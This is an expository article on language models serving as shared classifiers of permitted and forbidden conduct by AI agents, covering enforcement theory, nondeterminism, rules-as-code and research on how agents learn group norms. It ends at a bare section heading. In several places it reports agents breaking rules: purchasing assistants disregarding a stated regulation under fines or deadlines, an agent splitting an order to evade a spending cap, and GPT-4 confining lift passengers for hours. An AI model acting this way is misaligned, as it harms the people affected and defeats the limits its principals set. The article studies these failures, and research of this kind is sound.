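# Language models as public classifiers of permitted and forbidden conduct by AI agents

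## What a public classifier of agent conduct is

A public classifier of agent conduct is a language model that receives a published set of rules and a description of something an AI agent has done, and returns a verdict of permitted, forbidden or unclear. It is public in the sense that firms, individuals and other agents with no common authority over them consult the same classifier, and each knows that the others do. They can then act together against an agent, or the company behind it, without first agreeing among themselves on whether the agent did anything wrong. The idea combines a theory of law, in which ordinary members of a group do the punishing, with a technique from content moderation, in which a language model labels material according to a written policy.

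### Agents that buy

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given text. It writes whole answers by repeating this step. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that, unlike a chatbot, also takes actions for someone, such as buying things, posting messages or changing files.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that definitions of an agent differ in borderline cases. Their four working criteria for a survey of 30 widely used products required an agent to operate with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal over several steps, change something outside the conversation, and cope with instructions that leave details open. Nearly all 30 products ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a classifier built on one of these families would often judge agents built on the same one. Most of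 the products also do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a supplier may not know whether a person or a program has cancelled its contract.

Agents already make purchases for companies. Amazon's marketplace for business software now lets a customer give an agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). The customer can waive approval for some categories of product. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, told Shao that small, frequent purchases would become fully autonomous, while people would stay involved in deals worth millions. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026). In Amazon's system, the buyer sets the agent's limits for its own use, so they don't help other companies judge what the agent does.

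Suppose a large retailer uses an agent to choose among thousands of suppliers. The retailer has told the agent to go by price, quality and each supplier's record on deliveries and warranties, and has too many products for a person to check every choice. A local elected official writes to the retailer, urging it to stop buying from a certain supplier. The official complains that the supplier opposed the official's re-election and alleges that it engages in unfair labour practices. The agent processes the message and drops the supplier. A published rule, which the retailer has accepted, forbids agents to choose suppliers in response to political pressure. The retailer's other trading partners, many of them acting through their own agents, hear what happened and must decide whether to stop dealing with the retailer.

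This would be an easy case without the labour allegation, which lets the retailer argue in its defence that companies may properly avoid a supplier that mistreats its workers. But no court or regulator has found that this supplier does so, and it may be hard to establish which part of the message led to the agent's decision.

### Why enforcers need one answer

Refusing to trade with the retailer would be decentralized enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, use the term for penalties that ordinary people and firms impose through their separate decisions, without police or judges. Their examples of legal order without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe. Anyone who has to decide whether to join in such a penalty is an enforcer, and an enforcer who acts alone often has no effect.

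Hadfield and Weingast show this with a model of one seller and two buyers. In each period both buyers pay a price P in advance, and delivering as promised costs the seller c per buyer. By cheating one buyer the seller saves c. If only that buyer refuses to buy in the next period, the seller loses a profit worth δ(P − c) today, where δ is a number below 1 that discounts later income. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 2δ(P − c). The model concerns cases in which c lies between these two losses. With a price of 100, a cost of 55 and a δ of 0.9, cheating saves the seller 55, while a boycott by one buyer costs it 40.5 and a boycott by both costs it 81, so only the joint boycott deters cheating.

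The buyers in the model cannot meet to agree on a boycott, and they do not share a view of what counts as cheating. Each has what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of judging performance that the other buyer cannot reproduce. A delivery three days late might ruin a manufacturer that keeps no stock but hardly trouble a wholesaler. So the buyers need a third party that sorts conduct into wrongful and not wrongful for both of them. A council of village elders, a guild or a supreme court can do this. Anything that tells a group which conduct is punishable is called a classification institution. It need not have the power to punish anyone itself. Hadfield (2025) said in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, that its authority comes only from common knowledge that everybody else will look to it as well.

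Enforcers need one shared answer, and not merely good answers, because a boycott works only if enough of them join. A buyer who boycotts over a wrong done to the other buyer gives up a period's trade in return for everyone's continued belief that wrongs will meet a joint response. When the classification is clear, a buyer's failure to join means that buyer no longer finds the arrangement worth supporting, but when it is ambiguous, the buyer may simply have read the case differently, and nobody can tell which. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that the limits on how much ambiguity a group can bear may be sharp, but they did not prove where those limits lie. If half of the retailer's trading partners see submission to a politician and the other half see a reasonable response to labour abuse, the boycott is too small to matter, and those who joined have lost a customer for nothing. A verdict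 must also meet other conditions before enforcers will act on it.

Hadfield and Weingast also considered an arbiter whom anyone could ask about any case. They were doubtful because queries would be expensive, one arbiter could not keep up with a large market, and the parties would have to reveal private information to ask. A language model weakens the first two objections, since each query costs little compared with a lawyer's opinion and an operator can run many copies at once. The privacy objection still applies, because a retailer that wants a verdict on the official's message has to show it to whoever runs the classifier.

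### From rule and case to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of models, available for anyone to download, that classify content according to a written policy. Each model takes the policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion about the content together with its reasoning. Developers of older classifiers instead label thousands of examples and train a program to imitate the labels. The program never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples, so changing a rule means training again, whereas with the newer method it means editing the policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the model that works from the policy. The newer method also takes more computing, and in some of OpenAI's product launches reasoning about safety used as much as 16% of total compute.

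The text given to a language model is its prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends putting the policy in the system message, which is the part of the prompt for standing instructions, and the case in the user message. The policy should contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few short examples from near the boundary. For the retailer's case, the instruction would tell the model to return one of the three verdicts, and the definitions would have to specify what "political pressure" covers. The examples might include an agent that drops a supplier after a court has found labour violations (permitted) and one that does so because an official threatens an inspection (forbidden). The user message would describe what the retailer's agent did. The model generates its reasoning first and then the verdict.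 The operator can require it to add the rule number and a sentence or two of justification. The guide also advises providing a route to human review for ambiguous cases, which the verdict "unclear" can trigger.

This procedure can give different outputs for the same input. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that when the model reaches the verdict, it assigns "forbidden" a probability of 60% and "permitted" 40%. Two enforcers who submit the same case will then get different verdicts almost half the time. An operator can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token.

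Even then, the outputs vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, attributes this to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. A user's output therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which token ranks first, and the texts diverge from there.

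Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his place of birth as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The experiment measured differences in wording, not verdicts. Most changes in wording would not change a verdict, but in a close case a different phrase early in the reasoning could plausibly lead to a different conclusion. The fix also makes outputs identical only when the prompts are identical, and two enforcers will rarely describe a case in the same words.

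### The Model Specification Institution

An institution needs more than a model, a prompt and a server. In the 2025 talk, Hadfield criticised training AI systems on a written constitution, arguing that phrases such as "due process" settle little until a body decides what they require in a particular dispute. Agents would need such decisions "just in time", while they are acting. Hadfield and collaborators have since developed this idea into a design they call the Model Specification Institution.

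The institution convenes citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries under fixed selection rules, and these groups write and maintain a public rule document. AI developers do not choose the members, although they do when they run their own public consultations. Because general rules leave gaps, the institution also publishes authoritative sets of examples that show which conduct complies. It supplies shared reward models, which are programs that score behaviour, and developers use the scores to train agents. It also provides an interface that agents can query during a task. If a question is too hard to settle from the document and the examples, the interface can pass it to a human jury or return a prediction of what such a jury would decide. Juries continue to hear real cases so that the operators can check and correct the predictions.

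A retailers' trade association might set up such an institution and commit its members to keeping political pressure out of their agents' choices. Retailers could choose not to join. An agent could probably work out from the general rule that it must not drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. The labour allegation is harder to judge, because it matters whether any authority has confirmed it and whether people dispute the labour regulations themselves. The agent would need more specific examples or a jury for that case.

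The public classifier corresponds to one part of this design, the interface, with a language model giving the verdicts. The model could be asked either to apply the document or to predict what the jury would decide, and the answers can differ. For example, jurors who sympathise with the supplier's workers might excuse the retailer even if the document has no exception for unproven allegations. Enforcers would have to know which question the model was answering.

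The design also assumes that agents should take part in punishment. Hadfield left this open in the talk and asked the audience whether people want AI agents to boycott a company that discriminates in hiring. The argument in favour is that agents are replacing human trading partners, some of whom would have refused to deal with such a company. If agents never refuse, the company has less reason not to discriminate.

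A member of the audience worried that institutions which rely on AI may drift away from the people they serve. Hadfield answered that agents can follow human institutions without serving in them as jurors or judges. This answer only partly applies to a classifier that is itself a language model, because the model would decide the ordinary cases. Human control would depend on how many cases real juries heard and on who ran the institution.

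### Filters, graders and courts

A public classifier is technically almost the same as a private safety filter, and gpt-oss-safeguard could serve as either. They differ in who relies on the result. OpenAI stresses that the developer using a filter always chooses the policy and decides what, if anything, to do with the model's conclusions. A video game forum can write its own definition of cheating, keep it confidential and change it overnight without harm, because only the forum acts on the labels. If each of the retailer's trading partners ran a filter with its own policy, they would again be relying on the private judgements that kept the two buyers from acting together.

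Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers on benchmarks. A grader can be wrong about five answers in a hundred and still rank the models correctly, so long as its mistakes do not favour any of them. If a public classifier made mistakes at the same rate, each one would affect a particular company, which might lose its customers as a result.

A court is a closer comparison, since it also gives a public answer about a single case. But a court can investigate what happened. It has rules about evidence and about who may argue before it, and it can call the official as a witness or ask for proof of the labour practices. It can also order a remedy and have officers carry it out. The classifier works from the description that the querying party submits, and if that description omits the official's complaint about the election, the model will judge a different case from the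 one that occurred.

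## What shared enforcement needs from a verdict

Before dropping the retailer, a trading partner must decide whether the agent broke the rule. It must also expect enough others to reach the same answer, and expect that answer to hold long enough for the boycott to be worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast derive their requirements for a classification institution from these needs. Many of the requirements resemble those the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set for law, but Fuller was concerned with whether people can follow the rules, whereas Hadfield and Weingast ask what keeps self-interested buyers willing to punish. Their later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, traces the term "classification institution" to machine learning, where a spam filter counts as a classifier. Their requirements are easy to restate as tests that a language model can pass or fail.

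### Six tests

Uniqueness means that each case has one answer and that everybody consults the same source for it. The rules may be complex, and may even support several answers, so long as there is a recognised way to pick one. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker made that choice. A classifier meets this requirement if it always gives the same verdict on the same case, even when the case is submitted many times and in different words. Running two versions of the model at once violates the requirement if they disagree about the retailer.

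A classifier that returned "unclear" for every case would pass that test but be useless. Clarity requires definite verdicts that people can predict from the published rules. An operator can test clarity by giving the rules and some new cases to the people who would have to act on the verdicts, asking them to guess each verdict, and counting the correct guesses. Retailers should take part as well as their trading partners, because a boycott deters only those who can foresee it. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the room for error is smaller than any one person's tolerance for uncertainty would suggest. An enforcer has to predict the verdict and trust that the other enforcers predict the same verdict and expect it to do so.

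Conventional legal theory requires stability from the time of an act until the judgement on it, and the seller in the boycott model needs no more than that. The buyers need stability for much longer, because they bear the loss from a boycott now and benefit over all the later periods in which the seller behaves. The operator can check this stability by keeping a fixed set of decided cases and rerunning it after every change to the rules, prompt or model. A verdict may change only where a published rule change accounts for it.

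Generality requires the rules to address the situation of every enforcer whose participation the boycott needs, in terms abstract enough to fit unforeseen circumstances. If large firms and small wholesalers must both join, the operator can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the wronged firm is large or small, and check that the verdicts match. Generality is a weaker requirement than fairness. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter a seller by themselves, the model allows them to use rules that ignore wrongs done to a peasant. The dropped supplier may be in the peasant's position, because it has already lost the retailer's business and has nothing left to withhold.

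Reasoning is impersonal if its result does not depend on who applies the rules. To test a language model for this, one can submit the same case in the name of the retailer, the supplier and a competitor, and compare the verdicts. The people who run the classifier must also have no stake in the outcome, but testing the model cannot establish that.

Openness requires public reasoning and a chance for the parties to present facts that only they know. For example, the retailer may have logs showing that its agent had already planned to drop the supplier when the official wrote. A classifier meets this requirement if new facts change its verdict when they matter under the rules, and only then. Openness makes uniqueness harder to achieve, because each new fact creates another version of the case.

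In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast showed that clear and unique classification, together with their other assumptions, is enough to sustain boycotts. They did not show that boycotts fail without it. The later review argues only informally that all the features are necessary. A classifier that does slightly badly on one test might still be good enough, depending on how many enforcers must agree and how much a failed boycott would harm them.

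### Ten enforcers, ten queries

An example shows how much consistency might be enough. Ten trading partners must decide whether to stop dealing with the retailer, and the boycott works only if at least eight do. Each submits the case to the classifier separately and boycotts if the answer is "forbidden". The answers are independent, and each is "forbidden" with probability p. The chance that exactly k of the ten partners get this answer is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k partners out of ten. Adding the results for k = 8, 9 and 10 gives the chance that the boycott succeeds.

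An enforcer will join a boycott only if the boycott is likely enough to work. Suppose that an enforcer gains 1 if it joins a boycott that works, loses 3 if it joins one that fails, and gets 0 if it stays out. If the chance of success is s, the average gain from joining is s − 3(1 − s), or 4s − 3. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if s is at least 75%. An enforcer that joins needs at least seven of the other nine to join too.

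| Chance that one query returns "forbidden" | At least eight of ten agree | At least seven of the other nine agree | Average payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 95% | +0.79 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 74% | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 46% | −1.15 |

At 0.8, the boycott never starts, rather than succeeding about two times in three as one might expect, because each enforcer works out that joining loses on average. The break-even probability is about 0.805, so a classifier at 0.82 supports enforcement and one at 0.80 does not. At least with these payoffs, the limit on ambiguity is as sharp as Hadfield and Weingast suspected.

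The calculation assumes that enforcers know p. They would have to estimate it from the classifier's flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as wording or order. They could also submit the case several times and follow the majority. If each query has a 0.8 chance of returning "forbidden", five queries raise an enforcer's chance of reaching that verdict to 94%. Repetition reduces only random variation. If the ten enforcers describe the case in ten different ways, and the verdict depends on the description, repetition makes each of them more certain of its own answer without making those answers agree.

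### One published verdict

Now suppose that the operator runs the case once and publishes the verdict. If it is "forbidden", each enforcer knows that the other nine have the same answer, and the boycott succeeds as long as they all act on it. Even when p is 0.7, so that the classifier publishes "forbidden" 70% of the time, all of those boycotts succeed. The other 30% of the time nobody boycotts, so nobody loses anything from a failed attempt.

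Publishing a single verdict also means that one mistake can mislead every enforcer. Suppose that the retailer's conduct was permitted, and that a single query wrongly returns "forbidden" 10% of the time. If ten enforcers query the model separately, the chance that eight or more get the wrong answer is about four in ten million. If they all rely on one published verdict, there is a 10% chance that all ten wrongly cut off the retailer. The operator can recover much of the protection that separate queries provide by running the case many times and publishing the majority verdict, but that does not help if the model misreads the rule in the same way every time.

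Consistency and correctness are therefore separate requirements. A classifier that forbids any change of supplier after a letter from an official would be consistent, but it would be wrong when a retailer's agent drops a supplier because the letter enclosed a court judgement against that supplier. The classifier lacks what Hadfield and Weingast call congruence, which means that verdicts follow from the rules as published. Enforcers can coordinate without congruence, at least for a while.

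### How much error enforcers will bear

In the boycott model, a buyer judges the classifier against the buyer's own view of what counts as a wrong. Let r be the share of the wrongs the buyer cares about that the classifier also classifies as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast call the classifier "sufficiently convergent" for that buyer if r is high enough to make enforcement worth its cost.

Suppose that goods cost the buyer 100 and are worth 150 to it, and that the seller can cheat in 20% of periods. Without enforcement the seller always cheats when it can, so the buyer's average profit is 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20 per period. If the classifier catches a share r of the wrongs the buyer cares about, enforcement raises this profit to 20 + 30r, because the buyer receives the goods in an additional 20% × r of periods. Joining a boycott costs the buyer 20 now and brings in 30r in every later period.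 With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 270r today, so joining is profitable if r is above 7.4%. A patient buyer would therefore follow a classifier that missed nine in ten of these wrongs, because the only alternative in the model is no deterrence. With a discount factor of 0.5, r would need to be above two thirds.

These figures make a bad classifier look better than it is, because the model leaves out false accusations. Hadfield and Weingast assume that if a buyer has no complaint, the other buyer never hears of the matter. But anybody can submit a case to a public classifier, and every enforcer loses a period's trade with each false verdict of "forbidden". To extend the example, let false verdicts cause boycotts in a fraction f of later periods. A later period is then worth (1 − f)(20 + 30r) on average. If the classifier catches half of the wrongs that a buyer cares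 about, the buyer will tolerate false boycotts in as many as 36% of periods. If it catches a tenth, the limit is 3%.

Enforcers could therefore follow a consistent but often mistaken classifier indefinitely, provided that its errors stay below such a limit. If they do give up, enforcement will probably end suddenly. In the two-buyer model, if one buyer fails to join after a clear verdict, the other stops too. If enforcement needs eight of ten enforcers, two can leave without effect, but it ends for everyone when a third leaves. Enforcers might switch to a rival classifier sooner, though they would have to switch together.

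### Whether agents could manage without a classifier

None of this would matter much if agents could learn what a group forbids by watching its members, as a new employee does. Some evidence suggests that they can at least coordinate. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reviews an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, yet the population settled on one name without a central authority. But as Anagnou and Salge point out, the experimenters supplied the payoffs and told the agents to maximise their points. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" receives no score for treating political pressure as other agents do. Any of the ten names would also have worked equally well,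 whereas the retailer's partners have to agree about a case that none of them has met before.

Researchers first asked whether agents can work out which authority a group follows. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) placed an agent built on GPT-4 in a simulated farming village. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers were simple programs set either to obey a particular chieftain or to ignore the village's only one, and they criticised anyone who did otherwise. Some versions of the agent had an extra component, the normative module, which predicted whether the village would criticise an action and whether each chieftain would. It gave more weight to chieftains whose predicted criticism matched the village's.

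When all the villagers ignored the chieftain, the ordinary agent often kept obeying, even under criticism. The agent with the module almost stopped obeying once there were five villagers to learn from. When the village did follow one chieftain among several, the agent with the module chose the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the ordinary agent often failed to. The experiment had only three runs per condition and used a model that is now old. Its lesson for a public classifier is that publishing verdicts works only if agents also recognise that others follow them.

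In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model had only a group's behaviour to go on in working out the group's rule. It answered difficult exam questions alongside two stronger models, which followed a hidden rule about how to write. The stronger models shared their reasoning with the small model only if its message also followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The study used 48 arbitrary rules, so that the small model could not know them from its training. One required a smiley face, and another required the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore".

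A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rules, even when Claude Sonnet, a leading model, played the role. Wynn and colleagues then added normative modules that rewrote the newcomer's message before it was sent. The most successful design edited the message to resemble the others' and complied 61% of the time on average. A design that first put the rule into words and then applied it complied between 6% and 63% of the time, depending on the model it used. With one model, the editing design complied 62% of the time when messages had to begin with "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when they had to begin with "zorbax".

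In a further test, individual members of the group also had habits that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the rule, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the rule also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Copying everything might be a sensible precaution when it has no drawback, so Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and added habits that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy less when copying has a drawback, but the models did not become more selective. For the strongest of them, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

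Some of these failures are in execution, because using a word exactly twice is hard for a language model even when it knows the rule. The copied habits are stronger evidence because they appear in the descriptions the modules wrote. An agent with this weakness might see partners leave the retailer but be unable to tell whether they objected to the official's letter, the labour allegation or the speed of the decision.

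Stronger models do better but still gain a lot from an explicit rule. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models moved through simulated places such as a café, where a hidden rule might govern which door to use and a red X marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of learning, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, or 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol was also less prone to copying other agents. On eight rules it had already mastered, the researchers gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. It never mistook the habit for the rule, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight.

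The models in *NormGym* learned mainly from their own punishments, less from the punishment of others, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but the model revised its belief only after it was penalized itself. A purchasing agent that learned this way would have to lose trading partners to find out what drives them away.

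These experiments support the case for an explicit classifier, but Hadfield co-authored all three that tested how agents learn a group's rules. The groups in the experiments also had fixed rules that every member knew, whereas the retailer's partners do not.

### Acting on a stated rule

Telling agents the rule does not ensure that they follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. Across different wordings and fines, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. This range overstates their disobedience, because a third of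 the prompts said certification was not mandatory. When the prompt plainly required certification and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

Other information in the prompt could undo this. Adding a small, unlikely fine to the plain requirement cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the fine made the rule look like a price. In further experiments, the researchers told the models only that a regulation covered such purchases. When a manager had authorised the assistant to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. With a small fine and an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time.

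Okamoto and colleagues measured obedience, not willingness to punish, but an enforcer's agent could face similar pressures. The retailer may be the enforcer's largest customer, and a hurried manager may tell the agent to keep trading with it. A published verdict removes disagreement about whether the conduct was forbidden, but if each of ten agents acts on the verdict only 80% of the time, the boycott is no more reliable than it was with ten separate queries at 0.8.

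When the prompt reported that a peer company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two models. An operator might therefore publish each verdict along with how many enforcers acted on it, though a record of failed boycotts could discourage future ones.

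## Writing the rules: program code or natural language

A classifier's rules can be written as a program or in ordinary language. A program gives every enforcer the same verdict on the same facts, but many rules depend on terms that no program can apply. A language model can apply almost any rule that a person can write down, but two models, or two runs of one model, may apply the same rule differently.

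### A spending limit as code

Rules as code is the practice of publishing rules as a program, so that a computer can apply them without interpretation. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes that the term has no settled precise meaning. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, proposes that governments publish an official program alongside the text of a law. At present, each business that needs a law in its software translates it into code itself, and the translations can differ.

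Suppose that the retailers' association adopts a spending rule. An agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a larger order needs a manager's approval beforehand. Renewing a contract at the same price or less needs no approval. The program is three lines long:

```
forbidden = amount > 10000 and not approved_before_order
if renewal and amount <= previous_amount:
    forbidden = False
```

The first line states the general rule, and the other two state the exception. The program forbids an unapproved order for $12,000 unless it renews a contract that previously cost at least that much. The verdict depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the order exceeds the limit, whether a manager approved it in time, and whether it is a renewal at no higher price. The answers can combine in eight ways, so a drafter can check all eight and confirm that the program forbids only one. Nobody can check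 a language model this way, because its input can be any description.

The program passes the uniqueness test automatically, because every computer that runs it on the same facts returns the same verdict. A retailer can also run it before placing an order, without showing the order to anyone.

Statutes are harder to translate into code, because their exceptions are scattered. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for this. Its main example is a section of the US tax code that exempts people from tax on the gain from selling their home. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the previous two years. Many programming languages require the special cases first and the general case last. Catala lets later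 exceptions override a general rule, so the code can follow the statute's order and a lawyer can compare each paragraph with the code beside it.

### Where code stops

Catala is meant for laws that specify calculations, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues exclude laws that require human judgement about whether a situation falls into a category. The rule against political pressure requires such judgement. A programmer can easily write "if political_pressure, then forbidden", but someone still has to read the official's message and set political_pressure to true or false.

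Even precise terms require choices. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* points out that whoever codes a rule must also code an interpretation of it. Catala, for example, has no built-in meaning for "two years", so the programmer must specify one. In the spending rule, somebody must decide whether "amount" includes delivery, which matters for an order of $9,800 with a $400 delivery charge.

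Code also gives no result, or the wrong one, for conduct that its drafters did not foresee. An agent that splits a $12,000 order into two orders of $6,000 complies with the program, although any manager would recognize the evasion. The drafters could have the program add up all orders to one supplier within 30 days, but an agent might then place the second order on day 31.

People also make mistakes when they translate law into code. While coding French family benefits in Catala, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the government's own implementation. They also cite a software error at the US tax authority that gave nearly a million Americans the wrong relief payment or none during the Covid-19 pandemic. Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that the core steps of converting Catala into an executable program are correct, but this proof cannot establish that the Catala code matches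 the statute, because the statute is not written in a formal language.

If a public classifier had such a bug, enforcers would need to know whether the program or the text prevails. If the program prevails, they can still coordinate, but on a different rule from the one their members accepted. If the text prevails, someone has to interpret it. The unresolved questions Mohun and Roberts list include the legal status of coded rules and how to find and correct errors in them.

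The association could try to replace the open term with a coded rule. The rule might forbid an agent to drop a supplier within 30 days of a public official's message naming that supplier, unless a court or regulator has found a violation. The program would return "forbidden" in the retailer's case, and anybody could have predicted that result. But it would also forbid the retailer to drop a supplier whose deliveries had failed that month, and an official could get around the rule by asking a party donor to write instead.

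### How models read the same rule

A natural-language rule goes into the prompt unchanged, and the model works out what the rule requires. The model will return an answer even in a situation that nobody foresaw, though the answer may be strange. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4, now an old model, operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a virus lockdown, GPT-4 kept a couple shut in the lift for at least 16 simulated hours.

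Their main experiment measured how much models disagree about what a rule requires. The researchers adapted 56 rules from principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether a chatbot's reply to a user complied with each rule. The replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two of those rules, one on equal treatment and one on wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios.

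Entropy measured disagreement among the judges. If a share p of the judges answers "yes", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues then ran 5,000 scenarios on the five most disputed rules, with and without an interpretive constraint, an added instruction on how to read the rule. They adapted twelve such instructions from principles that American judges use. One instruction is to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to follow the rule's purpose, and another is to treat whatever the rule does not mention as outside it.

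For each rule, the best instruction reduced average entropy by a quarter to a third. The largest drop was from 0.81 to 0.55, for the rule on equal treatment. No instruction worked best for all five rules. The instruction to read for purpose reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but had no effect on a rule about preferring human control. An operator would therefore have to test the instructions on each rule, and should expect a slightly smaller reduction on new cases than on the cases used to choose the best instruction.

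Without the instruction, all five models still leaned towards the broad reading on average, though not for every rule, in scenarios where the narrow and broad readings led to opposite answers. This leaning could decide the retailer's case. On a narrow reading, a letter that contains no threat might not count as "pressure", so the agent's conduct would be permitted, but on a broad reading the rule exists to keep politics out of purchasing, and the official's complaint about the election is enough to forbid the conduct.

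Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, but in an easier test. A single model judged each rule under twelve different instructions for how to read it, so the result does not show that different models would agree. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful of two methods, training rewarded it for wordings that stayed close to the original and made the twelve readings agree. Average entropy fell by 72% to 95% for the five rules tested. For example, replacing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" lowered entropy from 0.34 to 0.02. The second wording is hardly clearer to a human reader, so part of the gain may come from how this model responds to certain words.

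Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One original rule required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its replacement required it not to "promote or condone" torture. A cake recipe arguably breaks the first rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it complies with the second. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most judged that this change kept the meaning. They were less satisfied with the other method, in which a model without special training revised the rules. That model turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

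Entropy measures only agreement, so it cannot detect such failures. A rule that nothing could break would score a perfect 0. Accuracy on open-ended clauses needs a separate check against human judgement. The rules in this experiment were also vaguer than most rules an association would write for purchasing agents, and the scenarios were ordinary chatbot conversations.

### An ambiguous returns policy

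*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) used a real commercial policy, Amazon's rules on returning goods. The policy requires products to be in "original or unused condition", for example, but does not specify whether headphones that a customer has tried for two hours qualify. The researchers wrote 40 return requests that depended on such gaps and combined each with ten simulated customers, making 400 scenarios. Four models, including GPT-5, played the customer service agent. Each talked to the customer and chose one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal.

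All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and all four differed in 13.3%. If each had drawn at random from the overall mix of outcomes, all four would have matched about 1.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated 98 scenarios three times, two runs of the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures exaggerate the problem for a public classifier. The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, and a model's answers to 35 of the 40 had already varied across three trial runs. Each run was also a new conversation with a simulated customer who might say different things, whereas a classifier can work from one fixed description. But human annotators disagreed too. They studied ten of the requests, found between three and five plausible outcomes for each, and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

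In a further experiment on 80 scenarios, Borkakoty and colleagues tried two remedies. One added text that clarified the ambiguous parts of the policy, and the other added a fixed rule for resolving them. Another model then rated the quality of the conversations and decisions. On average, the clarified text improved the ratings on every dimension and did better than the fixed rule. The researchers argue that the fixed rule did worse because it forced decisions that contradicted the model's own reasoning. Both remedies were instructions in a prompt, so the experiment did not compare a model with a program. Clearer text could also raise the quality ratings without making the four models agree more often.

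### Ambiguity collapse

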